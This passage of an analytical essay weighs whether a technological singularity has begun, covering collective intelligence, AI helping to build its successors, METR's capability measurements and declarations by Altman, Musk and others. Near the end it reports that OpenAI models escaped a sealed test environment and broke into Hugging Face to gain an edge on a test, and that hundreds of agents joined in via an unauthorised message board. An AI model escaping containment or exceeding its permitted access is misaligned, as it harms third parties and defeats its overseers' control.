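Axios' *The upside of humans* (2018) makes the related point that any organised group knows more than its members do individually. But people can coordinate badly, and networks might reduce this problem. Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence included large networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users. Other writers describe a "global brain", in which people are like neurons and the internet is like the connections between them.

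Groups on the internet have solved some hard problems. In the online game Foldit, players fold virtual proteins into different shapes. Axios reports that tens of thousands of people took part and that within ten days they had found the structure of an enzyme important to HIV research. The task suited a crowd because the game could score each shape, so one good attempt was enough. Chess suits a crowd less well because the players must agree on a single move before anyone can be sure it is good. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people on the internet who chose their moves by vote.

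In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new ways of thinking together rather than from better brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond a single lifetime. In their view, a Sumerian accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe who kept its grain accounts, because he did not understand their effect on the whole economy. They write that "the intelligence explosion is already here", and they expect AI to continue the pattern through billions of people working with even more AI agents.

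Part of their evidence comes from AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate between several points of view, although nobody trained them to. The researchers encouraged these debates and found that they helped explain the models' accuracy on hard problems.

That result supports the idea that argument improves reasoning, even within one model, but it does not show that improvements are accelerating. Good's mechanism also does not require the single giant mind that Evans and colleagues reject, since a thousand cooperating programs that designed better successors could start the same explosion. Their claim also covers Sumerian writing, so, as with Otto's notebook, it does not single out the present. Evans and colleagues do say that most of the minds involved will soon be non-biological, but how much that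 difference matters depends on what those minds can do.

### A new kind of organism

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) make a biological version of the claim in *Information in the Biosphere*. They argue that humanity is already going through "a major evolutionary transition", in which people and their digital systems are combining. This transition resembles the phase transition in Sandberg's list of meanings. They suggest that the result could be a superorganism, and they connect this fusion with the technological singularity.

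They estimate that the world stored about 5 zettabytes (5 × 10^21 bytes) of digital information in 2014, and that the amount was doubling every 2.5 years. One byte can record four letters of DNA, so the genomes of all 7.2 billion people then alive would have fitted into about 10^19 bytes, and digital storage held some 500 times as much. The DNA in every cell on Earth comes to about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. They expected digital storage to match that in about 110 years, assuming growth of 38 per cent a year, the top of their range. If storage instead doubled every 2.5 years, the 51 doublings needed would take about 128 years.

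The figures measure storage, which is a poor guide to intelligence. A million copies of one video take up a million times as much space as the original but contain no more information. The figures also show exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

For biologists, a combined unit is a new individual only if it varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so that natural selection acts on the whole, as Paul Rainey explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). The complex cells of animals and plants began when one microbe came to live inside another. The two became a new individual once they reproduced together and shared the same fate. Tools and language have changed human evolution enormously, but they have not created such a unit.

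Today's AI doesn't meet the requirement either. Companies retrain and update their models, but a person and a model have no joint offspring. Rainey thinks such systems can change which people or groups do well, and so influence human evolution, without becoming part of a new individual. He describes two other ways a new individual could arise. AI systems might reproduce and evolve as partners of humans, or children might inherit AI as part of their development.

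Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, outlined how inheritance could work. Parents' AI devices would copy their algorithms to a device assigned to the child. If some combinations of person and device led to more surviving children, those combinations would spread. This is possible in principle, but human generations last 25 years or more, so natural selection would probably need centuries to have much effect.

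Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg put the question to a wider audience in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), which compares the growing dependence between people and AI with the origin of complex cells. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the announcement from Rainey's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes the idea as "still speculative", not as a transition already in progress.

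A new evolutionary individual would not have to be a new mind. The merger of two microbes, for example, produced a successful organism with little or no intelligence. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human-AI combination would need to think as a single mind.

The transition might also be far older than computers. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a collection of papers, describes a proposal that groups of early humans, each with its own culture, became a primitive kind of organism more than half a million years ago.

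### Testing a whole society

Whether a society passes the level test depends on what counts as one intelligence. Intel can design a processor that no individual could design alone, and a large state can do a wider range of intellectual work than any genius. But ancient Rome could do that too. If organisations count, societies passed the test thousands of years ago, and we can't use it to date the start of a singularity. Good avoided this problem by comparing a machine with the cleverest individual. A stricter test would require a new system to surpass the best organisations as well as the best people.

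Industrial growth involves feedback. While the economy was moving from farming to industry, its doubling time fell from 900 years towards 15, so for a while growth also met the stricter condition for an explosion. The doubling time then settled, and Hanson cites figures for 1950 to 2003 showing fairly steady growth, with little sign of acceleration.

The speed test is a closer call. The first cotton mills opened in Britain in the 1770s, but Parliament did not create a factory inspectorate until 1833, so many workers lived and died under conditions that the law did not yet address. Still, governments passed factory laws, built sewers and extended the vote during industrialisation. The change was slow enough for society as a whole to adapt, but not for a weaver whose trade collapsed within a few years. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes a similar split in a future speed-up, in which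 accelerated people might find the pace normal while everyone else would soon be unable to follow what was happening.

Industrialisation has a stronger claim to pass the rupture test than any of the devices in earlier sections. For thousands of years, most people could expect to farm much as their parents had. By 1918, their parents' experience was a poor guide to work, war, travel and family life for people in the industrial countries. Companies and digital networks are harder to separate from industrialisation, and neither has clearly caused a second break of the same size.

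### How much the definition lets in

A definition of "singularity" that covers the steam engine or the firm may be too broad to be useful. There would be a strong case for including farming, writing and language too, and the word would come to mean any major change. Naam also objects to using the word loosely. He thinks it should refer to a point where the mathematics breaks down, and that people who use it for anything less end up talking about different things. He and Dvorsky disagree about much else, but both prefer more specific terms.

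Hanson has the best answer. His criterion for a singularity is a lasting jump in the growth rate of the whole economy. Fire, writing, computers and plastics don't meet it, because growth continued at much the same rate after each. Only farming and industry clearly qualify, with perhaps two earlier and more speculative cases. Such a narrow category is useful because past jumps are among the few concrete guides to what another might be like.

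Evans and colleagues defend the broad view on practical grounds. They worry that people who expect a single machine mind will write policies against something that may never exist, and will neglect the rules and institutions that large numbers of AI agents need. Their advice may be sound, but a government could follow it without deciding whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

Hanson's answer counts against the view that merging with today's technology is the singularity. In the growth figures for 1950 to 2003, a period that includes the spread of personal computers, mobile phones and the internet, he found no short-term acceleration that he could attribute to any particular technology. Those devices therefore do not meet the standard by which the steam engine qualifies.

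## AI systems that help to build their successors

AI companies now use their current models to develop the next ones. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, does a large share of the programming and research needed to develop its successor. This is the closest thing so far to Good's intelligence explosion, in which a machine skilled at designing machines designs a better one. Unlike merging humans with technology, this process can go faster the less it depends on people.

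### How the loop works

A new model usually starts with ideas for improving the last one, such as a different way of training it. To test an idea, researchers write the code, use it to train a small model, and compare that model with one trained the old way. The ideas that work go into a much larger and more expensive training run. Engineers then test the new model and prepare it for use.

People used to do all of this work, but AI agents can now do parts of it. These agents are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor. Better agents complete more experiments, which lead to a better model, which is then used in the next agents. This is recursive self-improvement in a broad sense, since the system improves its own ability to make further improvements.

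Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for an AI that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. "We are not there yet," the company wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). But Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought that in the near future "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it".

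### How much of the work the models do

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for Claude's part in its research and development. According to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026), Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means that it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction, under human supervision. Claude collaborated on about 90 per cent of the work, doing large parts of it under close human direction. This presumably includes the work it led, since the two figures add up to more than 100 per cent. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering that month.

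Going from nothing to a quarter in six months is very fast, but Anthropic made the measurement itself, and the first quarter of the work is probably the easiest to hand over.

Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked.

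These agents' performance varies widely by task. According to November figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours, but failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a model after training.

### Time horizons

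The best-known outside measure comes from METR, the group that ran the trial of AI tools with experienced programmers. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

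*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, *P* is one half. If *k* were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person less than about seven hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In early 2025 the figure was about an hour. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

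A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's human testers are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and most of the tasks are self-contained pieces of software work that can be scored automatically. The figure therefore does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for 27 hours.

The doubling time matters more for the feedback test than the horizon itself, because in an explosion the doubling time would keep getting shorter. The table combines the November figure with earlier ones from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the set of tasks in January.

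| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| November 2026 estimate | | about 110 days, on the new harder tasks |

Growth clearly sped up around 2024, but whether it is still speeding up is much less certain. Just changing some of the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth, and the November estimate is longer than the January one.

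*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons themselves were less reliable, because a consistent error in those times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth may have been easy.

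METR's November update also included tasks that a program cannot grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the loop because someone has to decide which experiments are worth running, and that decision is more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

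Ramez Naam, who argued earlier that companies are superhuman intelligences, thinks METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in a real laboratory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses a stricter horizon, the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, estimates based on METR's data were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's horizon was about 12 minutes by Naam's figures.

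The same company's agents complete nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, so the earlier figure is less discouraging for an automated researcher than it sounds. If both figures describe the same kind of work, success falls surprisingly slowly as tasks get longer, and much of the failure must have other causes, such as missing context or impossible requests. Naam discusses impossible requests as an objection to his own argument. His comparison is good evidence that models are less reliable in practice than on tests, but weaker evidence that they can't do long tasks.

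### Progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about AI systems helping to build their successors comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff worked from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

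Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an analysis using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

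METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers can't check it. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Estimates of the rate of AI progress depend heavily on whether they include models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks this interpretation is no longer plausible once internal models are included.

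If METR is right about the cause, the doubled rate of progress is feedback, but not yet an explosion. In Hanson's history of the economy, growth also jumped to a faster rate and then stayed there. To distinguish an explosion from a single jump, METR would need to find the rate rising again in 2027, preferably on a measure with a clear unit. A point on the index is not a fixed amount of ability, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how its designers built the scale.

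### Why a person limits the speed

People still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* notes. How much this slows the loop depends on how much of the work has to run at human speed. Call that fraction *h*, and suppose AI does everything else *s* times as fast as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

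1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the total can't exceed 1/*h*. The limit on the benefit of a brain implant has the same form.

| Share of work at human speed (*h*) | AI part 2 times as fast | AI part 10 times as fast | AI part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | no limit |

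At the top of the table, faster AI hardly helps. If people do three quarters of the work, replacing an AI that is ten times as fast with one that is infinitely fast raises the overall speedup from 1.29 to 1.33. Reducing the human share to half would raise it far more.

The calculation assumes that the human work takes as long as before, that hiring more people would not shorten it, and that nobody can do it while the AI part is running. It also assumes that the project needs the same mix of work as before. None of these assumptions is exactly true. For example, a laboratory can run many projects at once, and researchers may spend less time choosing experiments carefully if experiments become easy to run.

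METR's estimates suggest that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which requires an *h* below 0.6. If Claude sped up only the 26 per cent of the work that it leads in Anthropic's figures, *h* would be 0.74 and the limit would be 1.35. Claude must therefore also save time on much of the work that people lead, so Anthropic's figures do not give *h* directly.

Coding shows how hard it is to measure a bottleneck. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in the code each engineer produced by the second quarter of 2026. A comment on a July note by METR's Thomas Kwa points out that if engineers had spent half their time on other work that was essential to progress, they could have used at most twice as much code. So either the other work limits progress less than this, or much of the extra code has little value.

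Kwa considers two explanations in the METR note. In the first, which resembles a bottleneck, coding became at least 23 times as fast and engineers moved their time to the other work. In the second, coding sped up less, but the extra code was more useful. He concludes that the researchers' overall speed-up is plausibly more than twofold, though some of his colleagues disagree.

The limit of 1/*h* also applies to Good's loop. Imagine that each generation of AI takes a year to develop and doubles the ability of the last, and that people have to do a fifth of the work. As the machines improve, the other four fifths may shrink to almost nothing, but a generation will never take less than 2.4 months. The result is at most five doublings a year, or a 32-fold increase. That is extraordinarily fast, but the doubling time stops falling, so growth becomes an ordinary exponential with no singular date.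 (The limit is on the number of generations. Each could still be a larger step than the last.)

In a merger, the person contributes something that the machine could not do without, and the larger that contribution's share of the work, the lower the limit on the loop's speed. An explosion without such a limit requires *h* to fall towards zero, but by then the person has been replaced, so the merger has ended. An advocate of merger could answer that enhanced people would think faster, so their part would not stay at human speed. That is possible, but no present wearable or implant makes its user think faster, so for now laboratories can reduce *h* only by handing over more of the work to machines.

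People may not want to hand all of this work to AI, because their share includes checking what the AI has done. The laboratories are already debating limits on the pace of development. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for one.

### Whether the loop will run away

Progress might not keep accelerating even if AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Better AI does more research, but further improvements may also become harder to find. The outcome depends on whether the amount of research or the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster.

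Suppose the first doubling of ability takes six months, and that each doubling also doubles the amount of research the AI can do in a given time. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second will take 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. Even an endless series of these intervals adds up to only 24 months, so this is an explosion. If each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, every one takes six months. If each requires three times as much, the intervals grow to 9 months and then 13.5, and the loop gradually stalls.

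Researchers need computing power, or compute, to run their experiments, so a laboratory with twice as many AI researchers but the same computers will not learn twice as much. If twice as many researchers produced only 41 per cent more useful research, the first example would no longer explode, because each doubling would take about 6 per cent longer than the one before.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers how the findings from Anthropic bear on each link in this loop: how much research labour a better model provides, how much that labour adds to total research when compute is fixed, and how much better the next model becomes as a result. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he expected, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in labour. The third link seems a little stronger, because some recent gains came from new training methods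 that were easier to find.

The second link is the main reason for doubt. On the strictest view of bottlenecks, extra labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without compute growing faster, which counts strongly against that view. But a bottleneck could still appear later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but "still could go either way".

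METR is more confident on this point. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of several possible bottlenecks from the public version. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on a short series of data, and the last part of the work may be much harder to automate than the first.

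An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Companies had been using little compute for this method, so they could increase the amount quickly. The post expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their compute and could no longer be scaled up as fast. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then.

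Another weakness of reinforcement learning is that it works best when a computer can check the answer. Proofs and programs are easy to check, but it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was a good one. The loop would stall if models kept improving at checkable work while people remained the only good judges of everything else. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks fit this account, but they come from one round of testing, so they cannot show how quickly the gap is closing.

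The disagreement matters less for the near future than it might seem. Davidson expects fully automated AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, a pace he says "we can't handle."

### Four tests for the loop

AI systems partly meet the level test. Axios reports that OpenAI's Astra model solved or substantially advanced 10 long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science over the summer of 2026. AI systems produced further major results in the autumn. These results are better evidence than most test scores because the most able people in the field had failed to solve the problems. METR compares models' coding with that of skilled professionals, which is a lower standard. Models are still worse than ordinary researchers at some intellectual work, such as designing a useful test.

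The loop in which AI systems help to build their successors passes the feedback test, though the best evidence is data from one company, which keeps part of it secret. It is still unclear whether the loop also meets the stricter condition for an explosion, because the rate of progress has doubled only once so far.

The speed test is also partly met. The clearest signs come from the institutions closest to the technology. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it needed a harder set by November. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The rest of society has more time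 to adapt, because businesses have to reorganise their work before better models change daily life much.

So far the loop has not met the rupture test. Mowshowitz judges that events are several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own research. Many forecasters expected less, including the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But people who extended existing trends foresaw roughly what the laboratories would be doing in 2026. They disagree far more about what would follow if AI took over the rest of the work.

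## Sam Altman's gradual singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described the present as the start of a great transition since 2017, five years before the company released ChatGPT. He wrote then that people and machines had begun to merge. In 2025 he wrote that an AI takeoff had started. In July 2026 he said that people were "now, like, in the singularity", but in December he described them as being on the eve of it. He first attributed the transition to phones and social media, and later to AI that speeds up its own development.

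### The merge of 2017

Altman's essay "The Merge" begins by noting that people in Silicon Valley often discuss what year humans and machines will merge, with most guesses between 2025 and 2075. He wrote that people used to call this the singularity, but that the word implies a single moment, and the merge looked like a gradual process that had started a few years earlier.

"Our phones control us and tell us what to do when," Altman wrote, adding that social media feeds determine how people feel and search engines decide what they think. He said that no one person understood the algorithms behind these services any more, and that he found them very hard to resist. In a footnote, he wrote that he could still remember having an attention span, and that he was angry and unhappy more often but did less about it.

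This is evidence that people and devices are closely connected, but it is also evidence against any gain in ability. Someone whose phone controls what they do next and who can no longer concentrate is further from passing the level test than they were before they bought the phone.

Altman also described a process he called co-evolution, in which AI systems affect people, people improve the AI and build more computing power for it, and the AI works out how to make better chips. This loop does not involve phones. He pointed out that hardware was improving exponentially, that the number of smart people working on AI was growing exponentially too, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast".

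However, multiplying two exponentials gives only a faster exponential. If hardware and the number of researchers both double every two years, their product quadruples every two years, so its doubling time stays at one year. In a double exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking. For that to happen, the loop would have to speed itself up, for example if AI-designed chips shortened the time it takes to design the next ones.

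Altman wanted a merge largely because he expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better to have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". People might join this team through electrodes in the brain, or just by becoming close friends with a chatbot. But such a friendship would not give the person and the chatbot the same interests, and the company that runs the chatbot has interests of its own.

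Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that Altman was no longer talking about the traditional singularity, in which machines improve so fast that predicting the future becomes pointless. Altman's merge is the point at which human intelligence might start to accelerate, which assumes that the machines will want to bring people with them. Hudson was fairly sure that the merge had not begun.

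### The takeoff of 2025

In June 2025 Altman returned to the word "singularity", which he had set aside, in *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. This time his argument relied on three feedback loops. Researchers use AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Revenue from AI pays for more data centres. Robots might one day run mines, trucks and factories to build more robots and chip plants.

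Altman mentions the merge only briefly in this essay. He expects some people to "plug in" once good brain-computer interfaces exist, and says that "the merge happens slowly". In 2017 he included social media feeds among his evidence that the merge had started. He now gives them as an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones.

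Not all three loops lead to an explosion. Suppose each of a million robots builds one copy of itself a year. Their number doubles annually and passes a billion after ten years, but the doubling time stays at one year unless the robots also get better at building robots. Reinvested money grows in the same way. Only the research loop directly improves the system doing the research, and evidence from inside the AI companies supports feedback there, though not yet an explosion.

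Altman wrote that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything" and that living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He expected them to still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. His singularity of 2025 therefore fails the speed test by his own forecast. He also described progress as one smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If so, no point on the curve differs from any other, and there is no event horizon to have passed.

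The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, offers a better reading of "event horizon". Someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon without noticing, but can never get out afterward. On this reading, Altman's remark is about whether anyone can still turn back, and the fact that daily life looks ordinary is not evidence either way.

The essay's forecast that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" has held up well, as AI has since solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Altman was less careful in writing that ChatGPT was already "in some big sense" more powerful than any human who has ever lived. His reason is that hundreds of millions of people rely on it, which measures its reach rather than its intelligence.

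### From "in" to "on the eve of"

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said "This is the moment" on the podcast *Relentless* in July 2026. The phrase was an odd choice because he had once avoided the word "singularity" for implying a single moment. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) adds that Altman and his colleagues used to discuss the singularity at lunch "in a very not-serious way".

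A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for material that would help them with the test. The incident was good evidence that the models were skilled hackers and that OpenAI had contained them badly, but not that they could improve themselves.

By December Altman was describing the singularity as still to come. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, on a podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he agreed with the San Francisco technology crowd that people were "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, this contradicts his statement in July that they were already in it. He may have had a later threshold in mind. He expected the next generation of models, given a great deal of computing power, to invent things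 that nobody could have invented before, perhaps even nanobots or a space elevator.

Altman also wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying that his confidence that "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, would go well for people was "not super-high". The limits are meant to ensure that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future", and so to prevent the rupture that Vinge thought a singularity would bring. They also depend on people still being able to stop the process, which is hard to reconcile with being past an event horizon.

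Altman did not think the limits had to be permanent, "because I think people will get smarter". This brings back something like the merge, now as a condition for going further with AI. But he did not explain how this would happen, and the evidence from phones and implants gives little reason to expect it soon.

His view of history had also changed. In 2025 he argued that people would find new things to do "if history is any guide". According to the Chinese outlet APPSO, he said in the December interview that history is no longer a reliable reference. That is almost exactly the claim the rupture test requires. Just before the interview, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in widely used encryption. Eight technology companies then brought their switch to stronger methods forward to the first half of 2027. This was a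 severe shock to one field, cryptography, where people were used to planning decades ahead. But the companies knew how to respond and could set a date, which people can't do when earlier experience is no longer a guide.

### Others who say it has begun

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". In late July he gave a reason, quoted by Axios: "AI is already superhuman at many things." That is true, but the level test concerns intellectual work in general.

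Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, made the most specific claim. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes their August letter to investors as announcing that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. The passage reprinted in *The silicon god delusion*, a critical commentary on the letter, is more modest: "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". The Collisons said they had seen a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies, and had chosen to take it seriously.

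They report that the number of companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service more than doubled, and that new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, the largest jump in the company's history. The median new customer of 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than its 2025 counterpart at the same stage. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of the companies on a Forbes list of 50 leading AI firms build on Stripe, so the company is more exposed to the AI boom than most. The figures also cover only part of one year. Hanson's criterion for a singularity is a lasting jump in the whole economy's growth, and a rush of new firms could come well before such a jump or without one.

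Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun this year. He followed Vinge in defining it as the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. He did not mean that an intelligence explosion was complete. In May, he had suggested that AI might be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026).

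Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only "in the foothills of the singularity", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential". The table lists the claims in the main declarations about each test, whether or not those claims are correct.

| Declaration | Level | Feedback | Speed | Rupture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2017 | expected | claimed | not claimed | expected |
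| Altman, 2025 | claimed "in many ways" | claimed | denied | expected in part |
| Altman, December 2026 | expected | full loop still ahead | expected without limits | claimed |
| Musk, July 2026 | claimed for "many things" | not claimed | not claimed | not claimed |
| Stripe, August 2026 | not claimed | not claimed | not claimed | a break in business trends |
| Clark, October 2026 | not claimed | full loop perhaps by 2028 | claimed | not claimed |

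### What critics say AI cannot do

In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology and business, respond to Altman's July remark. They take the singularity to involve machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and they think today's AI does neither.

They point out that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are fixed by the time anyone uses it. The models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Most AI in late 2026 still has fixed weights. In his newsletter, Clark quotes a start-up that describes most AI as "trained once and then frozen". The start-up is working on models that keep learning after release. Bostrom compares today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

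Frozen weights are a handicap, but they do not rule out Good's loop, in which a machine designs a better machine and need not alter itself. A new training run produces that successor. Riemer and Peter reply that people start every training run and curate the data. People still start the runs, but they do less and less of the work in between, and models also learn by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

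Riemer and Peter add that AI systems have no goals of their own. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, makes a similar point about the Hugging Face incident. He says a singularity would involve an AI that escapes, sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models only escaped, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. But Good's definition doesn't require independent goals, and their absence is not very reassuring. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack after using an unauthorised message board. The agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, some of which were impossible to complete as intended.

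The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". He also noted that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired people. The rehiring is good evidence that AI can't yet replace many ordinary workers, but weaker evidence about research inside the few AI companies where the loop would start. Marcus also complained that none of the executives had defined the word, but the Stripe letter and Clark's speech both define it.

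The economist John Quiggin is more dismissive. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reposts his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book under the line "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". He is right that many of this year's claims are old. But Kurzweil has not postponed his forecast, which was 2045 in 2005 and is still 2045. Quiggin's line also appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an AI model, which addressed more than 370 open problems, so superhuman ability is not 20 years away in every field.

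In "The Singularity Is Not What It Seems", published in *The Atlantic*, Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel accept that a singularity may already be here, but argue that people made it through the incentives, investment and weak safeguards of the AI race. This usefully corrects talk of machines waking up. The level and feedback tests still apply, because people can lose control of a process they started and paid for.

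### What a merge would cost, and who would own it

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, is more concerned with where the merge leads than with whether it has begun. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) contrasts Altman's recent promise to build tools that "augment and elevate people" with his older remarks. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading people's brains to the cloud, and added, "I'd love that." He later signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

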